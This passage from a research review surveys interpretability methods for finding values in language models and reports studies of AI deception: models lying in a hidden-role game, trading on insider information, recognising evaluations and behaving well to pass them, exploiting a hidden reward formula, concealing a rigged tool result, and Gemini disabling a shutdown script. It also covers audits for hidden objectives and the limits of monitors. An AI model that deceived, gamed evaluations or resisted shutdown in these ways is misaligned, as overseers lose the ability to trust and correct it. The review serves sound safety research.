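In the middle-sized dictionary, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" had absorbed the general feature. In the largest, the general feature had recovered, though the specific ones remained. The dip disappeared when the researchers let small dictionaries use as many active features per text as the largest did, so the main cause may be too strict a limit on active features.

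Chanin and colleagues concluded that changing the size and sparsity of a dictionary is not enough to solve the problem. Their main tests used dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features. In the newer study, by Peng and colleagues, general features recovered best in dictionaries of about 65,000 and 131,000 features. But Peng and colleagues have not tested residual streams, where researchers usually look for values.

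### Features that miss matching texts

Researchers label a feature by reading texts that activate it, so they don't see the texts it should have responded to but didn't. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often features fail in this way. For each feature, they gave GPT-4.1 mini 15 short excerpts that activated it, but no label, and asked for ten new texts of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

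Most features in a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 1 million features scored well. But of 1,347 features that were easy to interpret, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 activated on at most a fifth. Human judges rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature "indistinguishable" from its original examples, nearly the same as the 83% for texts that did activate it, so differences between the new texts and the original examples don't explain the failures.

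Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those of about 1 million. It also fell as dictionaries grew in all seven designs tested at smaller sizes, including Matryoshka. This seems to conflict with the recovery of general features in the embedding models. The difference may be partly because Peng and colleagues allowed more active features as their dictionaries grew, and Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity rises with the number of active features.

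The true figures could be worse for rare values. The test left out features that were active on too few texts, or that stopped activating when the researchers shortened the excerpts. Only 2,061 of the 10,000 features sampled from the dictionary of 1 million remained. A feature for a betrayal that becomes clear only over several paragraphs would probably have been excluded. The new texts also closely imitated the old ones, so a feature could score 1.0 on forged receipts and still not activate on any lie by omission.

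### Deception features during lies

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested features labelled as deception in models that were lying. The researchers adapted a party game in which one player is secretly the leader of the Fascists. They gave each model an invented record of six rounds of play, told it that it was the secret leader, and had the other players demand to know which side it was on. Admitting the truth would probably lose the game. All 38 models tested lied at least once, although some had very few trials.

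The researchers then examined Gemma Scope features during the lies. Those labelled "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech", "deception and manipulation" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive in most cases. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions was reliably active. In Llama 3.3 70B, adjusting more than 100 features related to deception didn't stop the model from lying, although adjusting a feature for bananas did stop it from mentioning them.

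DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and the main text gives no activation rates. A simple explanation may be that a label like "misinformation in news contexts" describes a topic, and a model can lie about its role in a game without writing about that topic. Bluffing is also part of the game, so the model may not represent it as deception in the ordinary sense. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could have the model tell the same lie outside a game, to someone who would be harmed by it.

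The dictionary may still contain information about lying, even though these labels failed. In a second experiment, the same team gave a Llama model 149 prompts that tempted it to trade on inside information. Overall patterns of feature activity separated the cases where it traded from those where it refused. The most distinctive features concerned securities regulation, financial transactions, quantity fields and code for executing trades. This is weak evidence of a representation of deception, because the features could simply reflect the presence of an order in replies that make a trade and its absence from refusals.

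*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) provides better evidence that the dictionary preserves information about lies. Classifiers trained on Gemma Scope features from Gemma 2 27B detected lies about as well as those trained on the original activations. Such a classifier can combine many features regardless of their labels, so an auditor who searches for "deception" and examines a handful of results could still miss the relevant ones.

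### Different runs and different sizes

Training starts from random weights, so a different random seed can produce a different dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared dictionaries of about 131,000 features each, trained identically except for the seed. For a perceptron layer in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

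Smaller dictionaries gave a more encouraging result. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features each on the residual stream of GPT-2. On average, a feature had a match, defined as a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, in about 75% of the other dictionaries. Most features had matches either in nearly all the other dictionaries or in almost none.

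Removing unstable features changed the model's predictions far less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to allow for their lower activity. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones, whose labels more often described phrases and broader meanings. A broad, common value concept therefore has a fair chance of being stable, but a rare one has a worse chance, since unstable features were active less than half as often as stable ones.

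Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different runs occupy much the same region of activation space, even though their individual directions differ. For example, suppose one run finds three features 120° apart in a plane, and another finds the same three rotated by 60°. Each feature is 60° from its nearest counterpart, with a cosine of 0.5, so none of them match. Yet either set can rebuild any activation in the plane with at most two features. If the plane represented a value, the two dictionaries would contain the same information about it but would divide it into different concepts.

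Peng and colleagues offer a theory of why some features should be stable. They assume that each activation is a sum of a few "atomic" features and prove that, if the atoms occur in enough combinations, only one efficient dictionary can describe every activation exactly. Any smaller exact dictionary would sometimes need at least twice as many active features. A dictionary that is too small to hold all the atoms should still recover the most common ones. Their theorem guarantees this for atom i if

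p_i ≥ C × T(m)

where p_i is how often the atom occurs, T(m) is the combined frequency of all atoms too rare to be among the m most common, m is the size of the dictionary, and C is a constant.

The theory predicts that larger dictionaries keep the common features of smaller ones, and the experiments support this. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 features had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions along which data vary most, the overlap was at most 15%.

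These results are good for common features, but the guarantee is weak for rare ones. If an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows only with the square root of the dictionary's size, so guaranteeing twice as many takes a dictionary four times as large. In simulations, dictionaries recovered many more atoms than the theorem guarantees. The theory also requires that any two atoms sometimes occur separately. An assistant's honest replies are nearly always polite, so a dictionary trained only on those replies might merge honesty and politeness. Adding text by people who are rudely honest would help separate the two features.

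### Comparisons with random networks

A feature can have a convincing label even if the language model has learned nothing. Gerasimov and colleagues report that Heap and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random, untrained weights and still got features with plausible automatic labels. This is probably because even a random network's activations depend on the words it receives. A feature could respond to "betray", "traitor" and "disloyal" because those words appear in similar texts, even though the network has no concept of loyalty.

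Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. One version froze the decoder directions at their random starting values, and another did the same with the encoder weights. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. The soft-frozen dictionaries scored close to ordinary ones: 0.87 versus 0.90 for label quality, and 0.73 versus 0.72 for making targeted changes to facts. One feature from these constrained dictionaries had a label about kindness and positive traits.

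The researchers say that their random baselines "match" trained autoencoders, but this overstates how random the best baseline is. A soft-frozen direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can have a component of length 0.6 at right angles to that value, and training determines where that component points. The direction can therefore align with a concept much more closely than a random direction in Gemma 2 2B, which typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given concept. The fully random decoder did clearly worse at editing facts, scoring between 0.57 and 0.62, and explained only 58% of the variance, compared with 85% for an ordinary dictionary.

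Dictionaries with fully random decoder directions did well on one test that is highly relevant to finding values. Researchers picked the single feature that best predicted a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, and measured its accuracy. At one level of sparsity, random and ordinary dictionaries both scored 0.70. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, one will often fit a concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not an argument against using them.

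A search for values could include the same controls. If a dictionary for a trained model yields 40 features that appear moral and one for a randomly initialised copy yields 30, most of the 40 may reflect vocabulary. If the copy yields only two, most of the 40 probably come from training.

### Can a single feature capture a value?

The search for a value feature assumes that a value corresponds to a single direction, or close to one. The results on lying cast doubt on this. Moustafa and colleagues trained linear probes on general examples of lies and tested them on four specific kinds of lie in Mistral Small 3.1, an open model. They measured how often a lie got a higher score than an honest reply; guessing would give 0.5. For lies about whether the speaker is human or AI, the standard probe scored 0.76 at one layer and 0.84 at a deeper one. For false denials of knowing how to do something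 hazardous, it scored 0.14 and 0.13, so it usually rated the honest replies as more deceptive.

Separate probes for each kind of lie, trained on the model's activations after a follow-up question, scored between 0.75 and 1.00. The model therefore carries information about each kind, but no single direction for dishonesty captures all of it. An auditor may need several features or a multidimensional region.

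Sparse autoencoders can describe such a region with a group of features, but each run may produce a different group. One dictionary might represent fairness with one feature for equal shares and another for rewarding effort, while a second dictionary might have features that mix the two. Peng and colleagues argue that curved arrangements of activations are compatible with atomic features, because they can arise from features that tend to be active together. They found small groups of features that reproduced such arrangements for dates and colours. If values work this way, researchers should look for groups of related features and test them together.

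A deeper objection comes from holism, the view that words get their meanings from their relations to other words. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) defends a holistic picture of how language models represent meaning against the idea that they build meanings out of features. If they did, "king" might consist of features for being male, royal and a leader. Adding up features does rebuild the activation, but Grindrod uses an analogy to argue that this doesn't show that meanings are built from features. If someone printed each English word on its own sheet of paper and cut every sheet into ten columns, many columns would be interchangeable, and combining them would rebuild the words, but the columns would not be parts of the words' meanings.

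He adds that features don't look like basic units of meaning. A random sample from Gemma 2 2B included features for roofing materials, air conditioning and the phrase "working on". Dictionaries with tens of millions of features have more features than the language has words, so training does not push them towards a small set of fundamental concepts. He also discusses the philosopher Jerry Fodor's "residuum problem". If the meaning of "red" includes being a colour, something should remain when we take colour away, but it is hard to say what.

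Grindrod's argument is about word meanings, but a similar one applies to value concepts. Betrayal involves loyalty, trust and harm, and an act that involves no loyalty isn't betrayal. What counts as honest also depends on tact, promises and what the listener needs to know. The similarities between the vectors for Schwartz's values partly reproduce his circle, which is consistent with this argument. A list of separate features would leave those relations out.

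This is a good reason not to treat a feature labelled "honesty" as the model's whole concept of honesty, but it is a weaker objection to using features to study behaviour. Steering against OpenAI's toxic-persona feature reduced misbehaviour on many subjects, and that result doesn't depend on the feature being a basic unit of representation. A feature can usefully measure one part of a value if researchers have tested which situations it covers. Holism also suggests a way to compare dictionaries. Grindrod holds that two spaces represent a word's meaning similarly to the extent that the word has the same nearest neighbours in both, so researchers could check whether honesty features from two dictionaries have similar neighbours, even if their directions don't match.

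### When a search finds nothing

Suppose an auditor searches a model for a feature that represents willingness to deceive its developers and finds none. The model may lack this disposition, but the dictionary may also have left it out because it is rare, or split it among several features with harmless labels. Many dictionaries are trained mainly on web text, which contains few examples of a model's own scheming. The feature could also exist but stay inactive because none of the test conversations gave the model a reason to deceive.

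The value of a negative result depends on how likely the search was to succeed if there was something to find. In an invented example, the auditor starts with a 10% probability that the model has the disposition. If it does, there is a 50% chance that the dictionary has a usable feature for it, an 80% chance that the test conversations activate that feature, and a 50% chance that the ranking and label bring it to the auditor's attention. The search would then succeed in 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 20% of cases. After a search that finds nothing, the probability of the disposition is

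(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9) ≈ 8%

The auditor has learned very little. If the search had a 90% chance of succeeding, the same result would have lowered the probability to about 1%.

Repeating the search with new random seeds is of limited help, because every run is biased towards common features and uses the same test conversations. Larger dictionaries, more active features per token, and training text that includes the model's own behaviour in tempting situations should help more. The auditor should also check whether reconstruction error is unusually high on conversations where the disposition could appear.

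Auditors can estimate the success rate by training dispositions of varying rarity into copies of the model and counting how many the search finds. In *AuditBench*, sparse autoencoders did little to help the investigating agent find such behaviours, so a 90% success rate would be optimistic for that setup. The measured rate is best treated as an upper limit, since planted dispositions may be unusually easy to find.

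## Do other methods find internal values better?

If an auditor searches a sparse autoencoder's dictionary and finds nothing, the best method to try next depends on whether the auditor can already name the value. To look for honesty, for example, the auditor can collect honest and dishonest texts and train a probe on them. Finding a value nobody has thought of requires a method that works without such examples.

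### Detecting a value that has a name

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that classifiers limited to a few readable features mostly did not detect named concepts better than ordinary linear probes on unfamiliar kinds of text. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had predicted that they would, and with good reason. A linear probe can rely on any correlation in its training texts, such as honest answers being longer, and that correlation may not hold elsewhere. A classifier that uses only a few readable features should have fewer ways to go wrong. Features also did poorly at unlearning, which aims to remove particular knowledge from a model.

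These results are less surprising given that an autoencoder computes feature strengths from the activation. The strengths can't contain information that the activation lacks, and they lose whatever the dictionary fails to capture. At best, they present the same information in a more convenient form. Consistent with this, Moustafa and colleagues found that lie detectors trained on features did about as well as those trained on the original activations. In *AxBench*, sparse autoencoders detected concepts less well than mean-difference vectors, though those vectors had the benefit of labelled examples.

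Nanda and colleagues report that when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%, because the model recognised the tests and behaved well to pass them. When researchers subtracted a vector for evaluation awareness from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not beat it. But "this is a test" is easy to put in a prompt, whereas a value such as loyalty would probably need a larger and more varied set of texts.

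Probes can also give badly wrong results. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) corrects two earlier versions of the same study. It tests whether the activations of Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a model that runs the same layers four times for every token, reveal which of two replies from HH-RLHF a person preferred. A small network called the evaluator picked the preferred reply 95.2% of the time in version 1 but 64.7% in version 3. A linear probe's accuracy fell from 84.5% to 61.5%.

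Most of the evaluator's apparent success came from the order of the replies. Version 1 trained it with the two replies in random order but always put the preferred reply first in the test, and the evaluator had learned to favour whatever came first. Let s(c, r) be its score when the chosen reply c comes before the rejected reply r, with a positive score meaning that it picks the first reply. Kirin splits the score into two parts:

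content = ½[s(c, r) − s(r, c)]

order = ½[s(c, r) + s(r, c)]

The order part averaged +1.26. If the evaluator slightly favours the wrong reply, with a content part of −0.5, putting the preferred reply first makes the total 1.26 − 0.5 = 0.76, so the test counts a wrong judgment as correct. The evaluator scored 94.9% when Kirin repeated the original test, but only 19.2% with the preferred reply second. Using both orders cancels the order part and gives a corrected score of 64.7%.

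Version 1 tested the linear probe on examples derived from the same pairs it had learned from. Version 2 fixed this but shortened long conversations by cutting off the end, where the two replies are. That made the two conversations identical in 7.7% of the test pairs and lowered the probe's accuracy by four to five points. A researcher ranking features by their response to preferred and rejected replies could easily make the same mistakes.

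Version 1 also claimed that the model represents preference as a comparison between two replies and not as a property of each. This matters for evaluative representations, because it determines whether we should expect a single reply to have a readable "goodness". A linear probe can't settle the question, since

w·(h_A − h_B) = w·h_A − w·h_B

With a linear model, scoring the difference between two replies is the same as scoring each one and subtracting. Kirin therefore trained two small nonlinear networks. The one that scored both replies together was right 65.6% of the time and the one that scored them separately 64.9%, which is too small a difference to show whether scoring them together helps.

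The corrected probe still beats simple rules such as always picking the longer reply, which is right only 51.8% of the time. But it is far weaker than Gilg and colleagues' persona-dependent preference probe, which predicted a model's own choices between tasks. A model may represent its own preferences much more clearly than those of unknown annotators.

### Discovering a value that nobody has named

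Sparse autoencoders have a clearer advantage when researchers don't know what to look for. Nanda and colleagues describe a project on why models make up facts, in which researchers came across features that seemed to be active on a name only if the model knew facts about that person or thing. Steering with these features could make the model invent an answer where it would normally say "I don't know", or say "I don't know" to an easy question. A probe could probably have detected the same distinction, but only if somebody had first thought of it and sorted names into known and unknown.

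Nanda and colleagues conclude that sparse autoencoders are powerful tools for this kind of discovery, but that a purpose-built dataset works better once researchers know what they are looking for. The same could apply to values. A sparse autoencoder might reveal that a model treats some users' interests as more important than others', and a probe could then measure how often this happens.

However, a useful feature can exist without anyone noticing it. In *AuditBench*, the investigating agent had a list of active features but rarely worked out what they meant. Recent methods describe activations in words to make this easier.

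### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) also learns by rebuilding activations, but it describes each one in ordinary sentences instead of a list of features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build it from two copies of the language model under study:

- The **activation verbaliser** receives an activation in place of one token's embedding and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens.
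- The **activation reconstructor** reads only the explanation and tries to produce the original activation. It keeps just the layers up to the one the activation came from.

Training minimises the average reconstruction error:

L = ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here z is the explanation and AR(z) is the activation rebuilt from it. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, because choosing a word is a discrete step that gradients can't pass through. It writes explanations and receives a higher reward when AR(z) is closer to h.

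This loss doesn't require explanations to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both parts on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text. After this training, the reconstructions explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raised that share to 60% to 80%. Paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French lowered this share only slightly, so the two parts were probably not relying on a hidden code.

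Claude's summaries may still affect what the explanations contain. An explanation may describe the model as suspecting or planning something partly because the summaries were written in that style. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that starting from the summaries introduces unknown biases.

An NLA can also turn a sentence into a steering vector. In one experiment, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The explanations said that the model knew even numbers were rewarded. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and computed

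v = AR(edited explanation) − AR(original explanation)

Adding a multiple of this vector at a single token of the system prompt made odd answers more common than adding a random vector did. This suggests that the model's choice depended on what it represented as rewarded. The experiment demonstrates the method well, but it is weak evidence of a stable motive because the behaviour was sensitive to small details of the prompt and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

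### Invented details

The most serious problem with NLAs is that their explanations contain false claims. One explanation of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims about a text's general theme were more often true than claims about details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training.

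Researchers can check such claims against the text, but have no similar way to check claims about what the model wants. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a study by outside researchers, avoids calling even an implausible explanation false, because the explanation could conceivably describe the underlying computation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues dealt with this by testing whether the explanations changed as they should. They took 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing evaluation awareness if any of the 50 explanations mentioned it. The rate was 4% on ordinary coding sessions. It was above 5% on 10 of 16 sets of test conversations, including seven where the model never voiced suspicion. Making test prompts more realistic generally lowered the rate, and steering towards evaluation awareness raised it. A similar test for values could vary how much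 a sales assistant gains by lying and check whether mentions of deception vary with it. That would support comparisons between situations, but it would not show that any single explanation is true.

### Auditing with and without features

The team also repeated the 2025 hidden-objective audit, which used a sparse autoencoder trained partly on the invented documents about reward models' biases. This time, they trained both an NLA and a sparse autoencoder at the same layer and only on general text, then gave them to agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

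Agents with the NLA could find the objective without access to the training data. Typically, an agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then read explanations that described this as a known bias of reward models. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. According to the website Noqta, agents with NLAs succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with under 3% for the baselines. Even at the higher rate, an auditor would need many attempts.

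NLAs did not significantly increase the number of separate habits the agents found. They mainly helped agents see what the habits had in common. NLAs also raised the success rate of agents that could search all of the model's training data, since these agents mostly looked in data from the later stages of training. They did not help agents that could search only data from the first stage, which included the invented study, because searching for "reward model" led them to the study almost immediately.

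The verbaliser started as a copy of the audited model, which had been trained on the invented documents, so its explanations might have come from what it learned in that training instead of from the activations. NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models, which is some evidence against this. A more direct test would be to give the verbaliser activations from the model before it learned the objective. If the explanations still mentioned reward models, that information would have to come from the verbaliser.

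Another limitation is the amount of computation the method needs. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. Each activation needs an explanation of about 500 tokens, so explaining every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens becomes impractical. Calculating feature strengths or a probe score takes far less computation, so sparse autoencoders and probes are better suited to monitoring large amounts of text.

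Features can also help check an explanation. In another test, Claude Opus 4.6 used a calculating tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. NLA explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph supported this, since features for numbers ending in 91 were active while Claude was still reading the problem. The explanations mentioned deception only at the token where Claude gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that Claude had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

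### Activation oracles and the Jacobian lens

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about an activation, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" Researchers train it on activations for which they already know the answers, often because they gave the model that produced them a particular instruction. Oracles are convenient for asking about a named value, but less suited to finding values that researchers haven't thought to ask about.

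A question can also lead an oracle to a particular answer. If an auditor asks whether the sales assistant is hiding something, the oracle may say yes because that sounds plausible. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple changes in wording raised or lowered the scores by about 10%. When asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle confidently gave an unrelated explanation of why a brand name was memorable. The researchers trained their oracles on a single, narrow set of questions, so a broader set might make them more reliable.

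The Jacobian lens lists words for the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers, without needing labels. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in a later result would change if each number in the activation increased slightly. The lens averages these tables over many positions in many texts to get one matrix per layer, which converts activations into word scores. Anthropic says related research found an internal "workspace" in Claude that holds thoughts absent from its output.

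Some positions produce very noisy Jacobians, which distort the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe an improved version, the J++ lens, in the October 2026 issue of *Circuits Updates*. It sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster, and learns how much weight to give each Jacobian, mostly discarding the clusters that give poor results. In their tests, the J++ lens more reliably revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

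A list of words is quick to read but doesn't show how they are related. If "lie" and "customer" both score highly, the model might be planning to lie to the customer or suspecting that the customer has lied. An NLA can express the difference in a sentence, although the sentence may be wrong.

### Do neurons need decomposing at all?

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because neurons seemed to mix unrelated meanings. In October 2026, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability research company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for this and that researchers can study most neurons directly.

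In InceptionV1, an older image model, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change to the model's size or training data, 99% to 100% of them were easy to interpret. A lack of space therefore can't explain why the original neurons were so hard to interpret.

The evidence on language models is more preliminary. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately, as two "poles". In Qwen3-32B, an estimated 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Many neurons that appear to mix several jobs seem to do so because their original job expanded during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself".

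Cammarata notes that these percentages depend on how we treat weak activations and what we count as one job. The second choice is especially important for values, because a neuron that responds to both honesty and politeness might count as having one job, "good conduct", but an auditor would need to separate the two.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested how many neurons a model needs at once, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its perceptrons into "experts" and uses only some of them for each token. Keeping the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and setting the others to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They also grouped the contexts in which each neuron is active. According to *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), most neurons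 had just one such group.

inneratom-ai (2026) soon replied in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, which measured how many neurons each of 23 open models has to keep per token to hold the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, for example, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons needed still rose, because larger models have so many more of them.

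| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The reply also found that the original figure of 7.8% (320 of 4,096) left out an expert that the model uses for every token. With that expert included, the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons.

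The reply shows that readable neurons may not make the whole model easy to read. It does not refute Cammarata, because a model could use 286,000 neurons per token even if each had one clear job. For each token, an auditor of the largest Gemma 3 model would face thousands of neurons per layer, compared with 20 to 200 features in a typical dictionary. But this comparison unfairly favours the dictionary, since replacing activations with its reconstructions can damage predictions by much more than 2.9%. A better test would compare the two at the same loss. inneratom-ai plans to test the 90% estimate by labelling neurons.

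### What neurons add to the model

Some neurons seem to mix meanings only when we look at what activates them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what neurons contribute to a model's output. A neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream, much like a steering vector that the model switches on by itself. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates on prompts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on unrelated questions about who wrote one of the Gospels, and it adds "John" in both cases.

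In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Making the model get a fact wrong still usually required changing many neurons, although most of them represented related concepts. If values are represented in the same way as facts, honesty would be spread over many neurons, and an auditor would have to find the right group. Sparse autoencoders are meant, in part, to group related activity.

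In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) also tested neurons on practical tasks, choosing them by what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

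This last use avoids a problem with dictionaries, which may stop fitting a model after further training. Researchers can compare each neuron with the same neuron in the earlier version, without refitting anything. But neurons give an incomplete view because they belong to the perceptrons and don't show what attention layers add. The residual stream also has no special coordinates that researchers could read in the same way.

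### Why two laboratories changed their priorities

Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had stopped pursuing a near-complete account of how networks work. Nanda and colleagues write that in 2024 they mostly judged sparse autoencoders by reconstruction error and sparsity, which taught them little about what the features were good for. They now choose a concrete safety-related task and try the simplest methods first.

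In one of their examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro was told that it would be shut down before it finished solving a set of math problems. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looks like a desire for self-preservation. The team read its written reasoning and found that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. When the prompt stated that shutdown came first, the model always complied. The team didn't need to examine activations, but this approach depends on written reasoning that reveals what drives the model.

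The team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority because they did not seem useful enough to justify so much of the field's effort. It is still enthusiastic about using them to look for evidence that a model is scheming, and about testing them in audits of models with hidden goals.

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on December 3, 2026. Lindsey writes that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. It now focuses on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring for misalignment that models don't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Methods that translate activations into text have been more tractable, and Anthropic now bases some production monitors on them, though they are not reliable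 enough to be the main defence.

Despite the change, Anthropic is still working on sparse autoencoders. In June 2026, Der and colleagues called them "a valuable tool" in *Circuits Updates* and were extending them to whole turns of conversation. Both laboratories have lowered their expectations of a full decomposition, but a search for values never required one. An auditor can learn something from one well-tested feature even if most of the dictionary remains unexplained.

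The table compares the methods for someone who is looking for values.

| Method | Labels needed | Can it find unnamed values? | Causal use | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Many labelled texts or choices | No | Limited, since a good detector may steer badly | Learns something that only correlates with the value |
| Mean-difference vector | Two contrasting sets, sometimes one pair of prompts | No | Steering and ablation | Includes every difference between the sets |
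| Sparse autoencoder | None for training, but often contrasting texts for choosing features | Yes, if someone recognises the feature | Steering, clamping and ablation | Misses rare values and some cases of common ones |
| Neurons | None | Yes, if someone recognises the group | Steering and ablation | A value may be spread over many neurons |
| Jacobian lens | None | Yes, as single words | Mainly used for reading | Gives noisy words without their relations |
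| Activation oracle | Questions with known answers | Rarely | Mainly used for reading | The question suggests the answer |
| Natural language autoencoder | None, but training starts from a model's summaries | Yes, in sentences | Steering with edited explanations | Invents details and is expensive to run |
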